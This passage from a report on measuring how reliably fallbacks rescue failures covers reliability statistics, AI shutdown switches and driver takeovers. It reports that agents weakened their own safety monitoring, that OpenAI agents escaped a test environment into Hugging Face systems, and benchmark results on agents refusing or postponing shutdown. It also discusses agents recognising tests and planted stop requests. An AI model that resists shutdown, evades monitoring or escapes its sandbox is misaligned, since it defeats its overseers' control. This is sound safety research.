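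That calculation assumes each test finds every hidden fault. In the Association's example, a pressure-protection system reduced risk by a factor of 717 with perfect tests but only 295 with realistic ones, partly because the yearly valve test did not check for internal leaks. A stop button for an AI agent can also break unnoticed, for example when an administrator changes a permission. A weekly test that checks only whether the agent received the command would miss a background process that keeps running.

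### The limits of testing

However well an evaluator designs the trials, they cannot support a claim much stronger than their number allows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this argument about software for aircraft and other critical uses. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the assessor has no other evidence, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

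$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

With no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. The same reasoning applies to separate trials, so after 299 successes a fallback has roughly even odds of succeeding in all of the next 300.

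Restarting the count of trials after each fix can make a fallback look more reliable than it is. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a worse fault. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A fallback that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 trials in a row. If fixes don't change that failure rate, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such rounds. Evaluators should therefore publish the failed rounds too. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates how many trials an assessor should require when some have failed, so the earlier results still count.

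Faster computers have weakened part of the 1993 argument. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that simulation had made much longer tests feasible, but argued that doubts about the test software and the scoring then become the main limit. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling on what testing can show. An evaluator could simulate a million AI shutdowns overnight, but if the simulator always delivers the stop command, those runs provide no evidence about network failures.

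One response is to use other evidence as well, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof about part of the code. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses this evidence to set a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and then updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach, but they warn that evidence about the developer's past work adds little. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, an assessor who started with no opinion would put the chance of the next one meeting its target at 11 in 12.

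Few assessors can honestly specify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for only part of one and assume the worst about the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from one expert's confidence in a claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts from an assessor's confidence $\theta$ that the software meets an engineering goal. Call that goal a failure rate of at most $g$. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below a looser limit $b$. In the worst case, the true rate is either exactly $g$ or just above $b$, so after $N$ successes

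$$\text{confidence that the rate is below } b = \frac{\theta(1-g)^N}{\theta(1-g)^N + (1-\theta)(1-b)^N}$$

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 0.1% and the limit is 1%. An assessor who starts out 80% confident that the fallback meets the goal needs 173 successes in a row to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, compared with 299 under the standard method. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 326. The method therefore saves trials only when the earlier evidence is good. People will disagree about how good it is, and a company assessing its own shutdown switch has an incentive to rate that evidence highly.

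Related work relaxes other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows for doubt about whether the trials are independent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the conservative approach to road tests in which autonomous vehicles have some failures. None of these methods corrects for a test that leaves out an important kind of trouble.

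### When fallbacks fail together

A company that cannot prove one fallback reliable enough may add a second. If each fails 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But a shared cause, such as a network outage, can disable both at once.

The beta-factor model handles this with one number, $\beta$, the share of each fallback's failures that come from shared causes. If each fails with probability $p$, then

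$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the shared failures contribute 1% and the coincidences 0.81%, so both fail about 1.8% of the time. If half the failures are shared, both fail 5.25% of the time.

Shared causes matter even more when each device is reliable. In the Association's example, either of two valves can stop the flow, and each is out of action about 1% of the time. A rough calculation from the example's failure rates suggests that both valves would fail about once in 9,000 demands if they were independent, and about once in 950 with $\beta$ at 10%. In the second case, nearly all of the risk comes from shared causes, so a third valve exposed to the same causes would help very little.

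Two fallbacks can also fail together even if they share no parts, because some cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Suppose two fallbacks each fail in 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and 10% of cases are hard. Each fails 10% of the time overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both fail in 3.25% of all cases, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were independent overall.

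Testing each fallback separately cannot reveal this overlap. Suppose two fallbacks each pass 150 separate trials, giving each an upper bound of 2%. Multiplying the bounds would give a joint failure rate of 0.04%. Bishop and Povyakalo instead allow for complete overlap between the failures, which gives an upper bound of 1%, the same as for 300 trials of a single system. To justify a lower figure, an evaluator needs trials in which both fallbacks face the same problem.

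There is no standard value of $\beta$ for AI. It could be high if a company uses the same model for the agent and its monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about whole institutions, whose failures may become correlated if they depend on shared models. An evaluator can estimate $\beta$ by counting joint failures in tests. It is also worth cutting the network, filling the disk or revoking a shared password on purpose to see what else stops working.

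### Where the surgical analogy weakens

An AI system might behave differently under test because some models can recognise an evaluation, whereas a patient's bleeding does not depend on whether an auditor is watching. An agent that accepts a stop command in a test might resist one in real use. Test cases would then not match real ones, as the method assumes, and more trials of the same kind would not fix the problem. Realistic saved states and unannounced drills help, as does comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary logs.

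A complication in surgery seldom disables the ward's alarms, but a fault in an AI system may affect the system's own fallback. This is because the agent often runs on the same computers as the software that monitors it and may have permission to change that software. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

For another of their planted faults, Jia and colleagues instructed the judging agent to trust another agent's work without checking it, and then put errors into that work. The system that had scored above 89% under the planning fault scored 6% with GPT-5 as its model. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it scored 71%, largely because the judge often ignored the corrupted instruction. The experiment covers one system and two older models, so it does not show that weaker models make safer judges. But an evaluator who tested only the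 planning fault would have badly overestimated the fallback. Tests of an AI system's fallback should include some faults that have already reached the monitor, the stop command or the person on call.

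## Shutdown switches

A shutdown can fail in four ways: no switch reaches the system, nobody presses the switch, the system keeps running after someone presses it, or the system stops but leaves something harmful running.

Suppose an AI agent gets into trouble 100 times. A stop is available in 90 of those cases, someone uses it in 60, the agent obeys in 58, and in 45 of those nothing dangerous keeps running. Getting people to use the stop whenever there was one would rescue about 22 more cases, compared with one or two from making the agent perfectly obedient. Research on AI shutdown has nevertheless concentrated on obedience. Much less is known about how often a stop is available, how often people use it, and how often dangerous activity continues after the agent obeys.

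### Stops that nobody had or nobody used

The largest body of evidence on missing and unused stops is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez examined 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental. Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 241 involved a stop and 972 did not.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
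|---|---|
| A company or other private institution | 76 |
| A regulator or government | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 |

Only 13% of the stops came from anything like a switch. In a more typical case, Microsoft decided in 2016 to take its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages.

Perez asked whether a stop would have been feasible in the 972 incidents where none was used. In 340 of them, a stop was available, as with the button on the escalator at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. In 506 of those, the technology existed but nobody had clear legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

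The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision. Among these, the absence of a stop was a legal problem in 5 cases and a technical one in 30. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that tidy shared folders.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident independently. They agreed on what stopped the system, if anything did, in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. These rates correspond to 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models disagreed about whether a stop was unused or absent in 273 of the 972 incidents, so the split between 340 and 632 is rough. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed,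 and changed 5. The large share of legal gaps depends partly on a rule that treats deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. The finding that most incidents had no stop is more reliable, because 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had none.

It is still not a failure-to-rescue rate, because successful stops seldom reach a database of harms. Not every recorded stop is a rescue, either. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one hitting a child. The difference between the two is hard to see, and both decisions came too late to help the person who was hit.

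### Two stops in 2026

The database snapshot ends in May 2026, just before two unusual stops.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Access returned in stages. Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the method of bypassing its safeguards that the government had cited.

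This stop was available, used and obeyed, but it affected far more people than the order named because Anthropic had no more precise mechanism. It is also unclear whether anything had gone wrong. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that it had caused no demonstrated harm. An evaluator would have to settle that dispute before scoring the case as a rescue or a wrongful activation.

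In July, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the internal prototype involved.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The rescue therefore failed if the harm being measured is access to private data, but apparently succeeded if it is corruption of public models. Hugging Face, the victim, carried out the rescue. A shutdown switch at OpenAI was little use while nobody there had connected the intrusion with the company's agents.

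### Do agents stop when asked?

Among the 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. In one of them, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. Earlier experiments had shown that some models will sabotage a shutdown mechanism or act against their operators, mostly in scenarios designed to provoke such behavior.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models obey requests to stop during more ordinary work. They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop, then gave each history to a model and recorded what it did next. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

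There were six requests:

- a plain "Stop now, please";
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer;
- an emergency elsewhere that needed the computing resources;
- a scheduled shutdown;
- a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task;
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process.

The design called for 63,000 responses, using seven models, 150 recordings, six requests and ten sampled positions in each recording. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or kept issuing commands for its task.

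| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 96.8% | 90.3% | 96.7% |
| Non-compliant | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Neither | 2.4% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Highest non-compliance by one model | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

Two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, were non-compliant at most 0.3% of the time in every setting.

The "neither" row covers replies, such as empty or malformed ones, that neither registered a stop nor did any work. In real use, the surrounding software might treat such a reply as an error and prompt the agent again, which would keep it running. If these replies count as failures, the share that did not stop is 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%. Counting them also changes the ranking on Terminal-Bench, where DeepSeek failed to register a stop 28.5% of the time and Qwen 26.1%, although Qwen has the higher published rate.

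Compliance also depended on the reason given for the request. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance was 6.4% for a scheduled shutdown but 1.1% when the team had cancelled the task. Some models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Timing had no consistent effect. Non-compliance rose towards the end of the recording on SWE-bench, fell towards the end on Terminal-Bench and stayed flat on SWE-chat.

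A separate model labelled the reasons agents gave for continuing. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. On SWE-chat, 26% put the task first. In another 18.5%, the agent agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing, which is closer to a clerical error. A real stop button could fail in the same way, although clearer commands would probably prevent this.

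### Genuine and planted requests

An agent that stops for anyone is also a problem, since a stranger could halt it by hiding a message in a file. The signature check was meant to let agents distinguish genuine shutdown commands from such messages. Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the check, and reported that Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. The comparison exaggerates the change, because only the runs without the check counted replies in the "neither" group as non-compliant.

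For both conditions, the table counts every reply that did not register a stop. The last column shows how often each model wrongly stopped when the researchers hid the overseer's order in material the agent was reading, such as a code file. They ran this test only without signatures.

| Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
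|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when the check was available. DeepSeek did much worse, with a fifth of its replies falling into the "neither" group, possibly because the longer instructions confused it. It is unclear how much the check itself helped. GPT-5.6-Sol obtained a verified signature in only 7% of its Terminal-Bench responses and almost always stopped anyway, so telling a model that a request is signed may be enough. Verification did not guarantee compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

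Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without a way to check a request's source face a trade-off between ignoring genuine shutdown requests and stopping for planted ones. Gemini's results fit this conclusion, since it nearly always stopped for genuine requests and usually stopped for planted ones. But the planted requests all used the overseer's order, which most models readily obeyed when it arrived openly. Without signatures, Kimi and DeepSeek stopped for that order every time on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5 stopped 96% of the time, yet all three mostly ignored the same words inside a file. They could apparently use a message's location to judge its source. An attacker who can put the order where genuine requests arrive would defeat this method, and the study did not test whether a signature check would protect an agent from planted requests.

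### Could the models tell it was a test?

To see how realistic the tests looked, the researchers asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The SWE-chat average was only 0.43 without the request, so the request itself made those transcripts look much more like tests.

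The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79, and the same judges gave an average of 0.81 to a separate collection of transcripts from real use, so the tests looked about as real to them as ordinary work. However, these scores come from outside judges and do not show what the tested models recognised. The SWE-chat results are probably the best guide of the three to real behaviour, at least for coding.

### Making the agent stop

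An operator can stop an agent without its cooperation. The model only produces text, and a program around it, often called a harness, turns that text into actions. If the harness stops carrying out actions, the agent can't act, whatever text the model produces.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compares leaving models to obey a halt signal with having the harness enforce it, on the same task. Six models received the signal in their tool results. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%) and took 195 further actions after the signal. When the harness enforced the halt, all 120 trials stopped with no further tool actions. The harness halted none of the 60 trials without a signal.

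The 23% stop rate looks far worse than the ShutdownMod results, but the shutdown signal arrived in a place where a cautious model has reason to distrust instructions. The Gemini model stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models stopped in 8 trials combined. Gemini was also the model most easily stopped by planted requests in ShutdownMod, which counted such stops as gullibility rather than obedience.

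The harness achieved a perfect result because its design prevents it from continuing the loop once it receives the signal. The test showed that this engineering worked with six real models, but it did not measure how often the signal would arrive in time, and it covered only actions that pass through the harness.

### What keeps running

Suppose an agent that tidies shared folders has asked a second agent to clear the archive, scheduled a deletion for midnight and launched a script that is still working through a list of files. If an engineer then stops the first agent, all three jobs can still delete files because they no longer depend on it.

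*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same danger when a supervising agent launches others and is then terminated, and recommends that the stop signal pass down to every agent below it. That is harder than it sounds. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system:

- the model;
- its connections to tools;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
- the servers that run the model;
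- the processors;
- the power supply.

Different companies often control the points at which an AI system can be shut down, and a halt at any one of them leaves some of the system's effects in place. For example, stopping the model does not cancel commands it has already issued. Cutting the power may destroy the logs, and it does not recall messages the agent has already sent.

Even a single program can report a stop too early. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the controls in current agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents. The tests used small programs with no language model, so any failure came from the framework. In some tests, a tool finished its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, so an engineer could see "cancelled" on the screen just before a file was deleted. In others, an action went through after the framework had reported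 a timeout.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a stop should guarantee. Once the harness accepts the stop, no new tool should start, requests for a person's approval should close, and helper agents should stop. Those guarantees passed tests. Two other guarantees remain open: that the model later receives a true account of what was interrupted, and that the program exits properly. The account matters if someone resumes the agent, because if it wrongly indicates that a deletion failed, the agent may repeat the deletion. The paper also describes a brief period during start-up when killing a run leaves its command running.

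Stopping the agent can trigger the harm. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Operators have to disable that task before they stop the agent. If the agent is running a service that people need, a trusted replacement must take over first, just as someone had to secure the train at Lac-Mégantic before its engine could safely stay off.

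Lu's solution is a coordinated shutdown. The system keeps a record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the agents cannot alter it. To stop the agents, a controller uses the record to cancel running and pending work, disable schedules and withdraw permissions. It also removes saved instructions that could restart the work. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated jobs to be safe.

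### Checking that everything has stopped

The check on whether a stop worked should be independent of both the agent and the software that stopped it. Lu proposes a separate verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and permissions that still work. It must use evidence that neither the agents nor the shutdown software can alter. The verifier can be much simpler than the agent, because checking whether a script is still running does not require understanding why the agent launched it. In an emergency, the verifier should run after the stop so that checking does not delay the shutdown.

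Outside services are harder to check because a payment company, for example, may hold an instruction that the agent sent before the stop and carry it out an hour later. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) deals with this in two stages. The operator first withdraws the authority behind the agent's work, so that nothing can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then blocks further actions that rely on that authority. The shutdown is complete only when every service has done this and there is a record of each action that a service accepted before its block began.

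A complete shutdown guarantees that no new action will begin, but actions accepted before it may still go ahead. A payment accepted just before the shutdown, for example, can still cause a loss. An evaluator should therefore record both when the agent acknowledged the stop and when the last harmful action took effect. If the agent acknowledges after one second but a queued deletion runs 40 seconds later, the stop counts as taking at least 40 seconds of the time budget.

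Lu's design and the two-stage revocation are proposals for building and checking a stop mechanism. Neither includes a figure for how often such a mechanism would leave work running in practice.

### The test that is missing

ShutdownMod measures compliance rather than rescue, because its recordings show ordinary work in which nothing had necessarily gone wrong. The researchers also blocked the agents' commands, so a reply that registered a stop does not show that a real process would have ended and stayed ended.

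Agents could be more or less likely to obey a stop command once something has gone wrong. An agent that has just noticed its own mistake may stop readily. But an agent that has mistaken a planted instruction for its operator's may also mistake the operator's stop command for an attack, in which case the same error would both cause the problem and keep the switch from working. Suspicion was already the most common stated reason for carrying on in Terminal-Bench.

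The method would adapt well to testing rescue, because it works with any recording. An evaluator could start from recordings that end just after trouble has begun and follow the same protocol as for any other fallback. For a shutdown switch, that means letting the agent's commands run, restoring its background jobs as well as its files, and sending the stop after the delays a real engineer or monitor would need. An independent verifier would then check what is still running. Each case would run once with no stop, once with a request that the agent stop, and once with the harness enforcing a stop.

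The results for 200 cases might look like this:

| | No stop | Agent asked to stop | Harness enforces the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases ending in lost files | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Failure-to-rescue rate | 60% | 30% | 20% |

In this invented example, the enforced stop has a compliance rate of 100% but still fails in a fifth of cases, because it comes too late or leaves something running. The evaluator could tell which from the verifier's records. Asking the agent to stop fails in 20 more cases than the enforced stop, a rough measure of the harm from disobedience. To count wrongful activations separately, the evaluator would also need to test ordinary runs and forged requests.

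### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for a way to stop an AI system. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system must build this in, and the organisation using it must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

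The Act mentions a safe state, so it goes further than a rule that requires only an off switch. But Perez points out that the Act never defines a safe state or explains how a system reaches one. It also does not specify who may order a halt, or on what evidence. The stop requirement sets no maximum time or acceptable failure rate, and it does not require a test while something is going wrong. IEC 61508, by contrast, sets numerical failure bands for industrial protective devices. Under the Act, a supplier could present a button that halts an idle agent without knowing how often it would prevent harm.

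Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to stopping a system in operation. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and to preserve the records when they do, but it has not become law.

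Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closest to a measurement. It requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off its features, and how long each would take to reach every place where the system runs. An evaluator could compare that time with the time budget for a given kind of problem.

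## Human takeovers

A person who takes over from an AI system usually has more to do than someone who presses a stop button. A driver who takes the wheel has to work out what is happening on the road and then steer through it, often within seconds. Most measurements of takeovers come from conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take back control at short notice.

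### From alert to action

In a takeover, the driver receives an alert, turns to the road, understands what is wrong, decides what to do and acts. Each step uses some of the available time.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested drivers in a simulated car that travelled at 100 km/h and asked for help 7 seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. A driver who slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 77 metres to stop. To avoid the crash by braking alone, that driver has to start within 4.2 seconds. The takeover might go like this:

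| Step | What the driver does | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hears the beeps | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Attention | Looks up from a phone | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Understanding | Sees that the lane is blocked | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Decision | Chooses to brake, not change lanes | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Action | Presses the brake | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The split between steps is invented, but the total of 2.7 seconds matches the average in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. Drivers took longer when holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster when the alert was a sound or vibration rather than only a visual message.

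Distraction seems to affect drivers' understanding more than their movements. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, cite an experiment in which a harder side task did not delay drivers in putting their hands back on the wheel but made them drive worse afterwards.

Sometimes the alert comes too late. In road tests of two production-style systems, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) found that the cars alerted the driver about half a second before they left their lane. Hardly any driver could complete all five steps in that time.

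Drivers who get no alert have to notice the problem themselves. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites a study in which drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving when the automation failed to react to a braking car ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 to 42 metres during that delay.

### How often drivers crash

Some experiments count crashes, so they give a failure-to-rescue rate for one situation. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not react and gave no warning. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

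Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but those who crashed did not understand that they needed to take over. They said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, repeated the scenario with a car that did ask the driver to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. The obstacle was clearly visible only for the last 3 seconds. None of the 33 drivers crashed. Both groups took about the same time to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation, but those with the longer warning started braking sooner, sometimes before they could see the obstacle.

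Schnebelen and colleagues set a harder task in a simulator. Drivers read a text for about six minutes while the car drove itself. The car then signalled them to take over, 8 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle, just as two faster cars were approaching in the next lane. Of 113 drivers, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars. That car entered their blind spot 3 seconds after the signal, so a driver who checked the mirror after 4 seconds still had time to steer but could no longer see it.

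| Study | Warning before the obstacle | Crashes | Failure-to-rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | None | 21 of 76 | 28% |
| Schnebelen and colleagues | 8 seconds | 50 of 113 | 44% |
| Pipkorn and colleagues, late request | 9 seconds | 0 of 17 | 0% (95% upper bound 16%) |
| Pipkorn and colleagues, early request | 18 seconds | 0 of 16 | 0% (95% upper bound 17%) |

The 44% figure for an 8-second warning is due to the traffic in the scenario, which Schnebelen and colleagues chose because it had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study. The figure can't be generalized to other takeovers, and the table doesn't show that an 8-second warning is worse than none. The comparison between Victor's drivers and Pipkorn's is fairer because they faced nearly the same scenario, and a gap of 28% to zero is too large to be chance. But Pipkorn's drivers were all Volvo employees,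 and the researchers had told them to be ready for a request at any time.

It is harder to find out how many drivers never respond. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five of their 118 participants because of technical problems or improper takeovers, which included not responding at all. Counting all five as failures would raise the failure rate only from 44% to 47%. In a study with no crashes among 33 drivers, adding five such cases would raise it from zero to 13%. A driver who never responds is a clear case of failed rescue, so researchers should report these cases separately instead of excluding them along with technical problems.

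### Warning time, traffic and sleep

Drivers take over more slowly when they get more warning. According to a review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, each additional second of warning lengthens the average takeover time by 0.27 seconds, which leaves about 0.73 seconds more for avoiding a crash. In most of the review's experiments, drivers got the warning when the danger was already in view, so the figure may not hold for much earlier warnings.

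*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds recommended warning times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing.

In a 2025 simulator experiment, Liang and colleagues had 57 drivers complete nine takeovers each. They varied the traffic, from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the difficulty of the drivers' memory tasks. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision but had no clear effect on braking or steering.

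Drivers did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control. They took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so they would need about 8 seconds' warning, but someone who takes 5 seconds would need 10 or 11. The researchers therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and time the warning to match. These drivers had practised, and each takeover request came within a minute of the automation starting, so they were probably more alert than someone an hour into a journey.

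Sleep is an extreme case. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people nap in a simulator for up to an hour, then woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over (*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*). The same team's earlier analysis of these drives found more driving errors after deeper sleep. Takeovers were clearly slower only after the lightest sleep, so measuring takeover time alone would have missed the drivers who drove worst. Their hearts beat faster while their brain activity still resembled sleep, and the researchers recommend giving people time to recover before they take control. In a 2011 Air Canada incident that injured seven passengers, the first officer had returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap.

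### Why an average takeover time is not a failure rate

Like mean time to recovery, an average takeover time can look safe even when the slowest cases exceed the time budget. Most drivers respond quickly but a few take much longer, which Liang and colleagues cite in their review as a reason not to design warnings around the mean. Average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis. In the same analysis, times varied more in conditions with longer averages, so the slowest drivers' times increase by more than the average does.

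Ranking designs by average takeover time can also favour the more dangerous one. In a 2013 experiment that the review lists, drivers responded after 2.1 seconds when they had a 5-second warning and after 2.9 seconds when they had a 7-second warning. The shorter warning therefore left them 2.9 seconds to avoid the obstacle, instead of 4.1.

A fast response can still be wrong. Many of the drivers who hit the overtaking car in the French simulator had presumably responded in time to avoid the stationary car. To calculate a failure-to-rescue rate, researchers have to record how each case ended.

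### Disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, meaning times when the automation hands over control after detecting a failure or the test driver takes over for safety. News stories often use the counts to rank companies, but the counts do not measure how well drivers rescue cars.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* notes that Google's report from December 2015 listed 272 cases in which the car detected a failure and handed control to the driver. Google's report also listed 69 cases in which the driver took over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them if the driver had not intervened. By that estimate, fewer than one in five of these takeovers prevented a collision, though the others may have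 been sensible precautions.

The counts also leave out cases in which the driver should have taken over but didn't. A missed problem that leads to a crash appears in a separate crash report, but one that causes no harm may not be recorded anywhere. A company that tells its drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements and may well have fewer crashes. The drivers are also paid to watch the road, so their record is weak evidence of how well a car owner who is reading would take over.

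### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

When one of Waymo's driverless taxis meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers it or suggests a path. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes. It can usually slow down or stop while it waits, so the remote worker often has much longer to respond than a driver at the wheel would. However, a car that waits in the middle of a junction creates a new problem.

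On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said in a blog post three days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help.

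The power cut was a shared cause, because it made many cars need help at once and so overloaded the people meant to give it. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two questions a minute, and the cars normally send 15 a minute. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 questions are waiting, and a new one will take five minutes to reach the front. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this problem, because each worker is still performing as well as before.

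The 7,000 successful crossings do not give a failure-to-rescue rate either, because many of the cars crossed without asking for help and so needed no rescue. Calculating the rate would require the number of requests, how long each car waited and how many waits ended in a defined harm, such as blocking a fire engine.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

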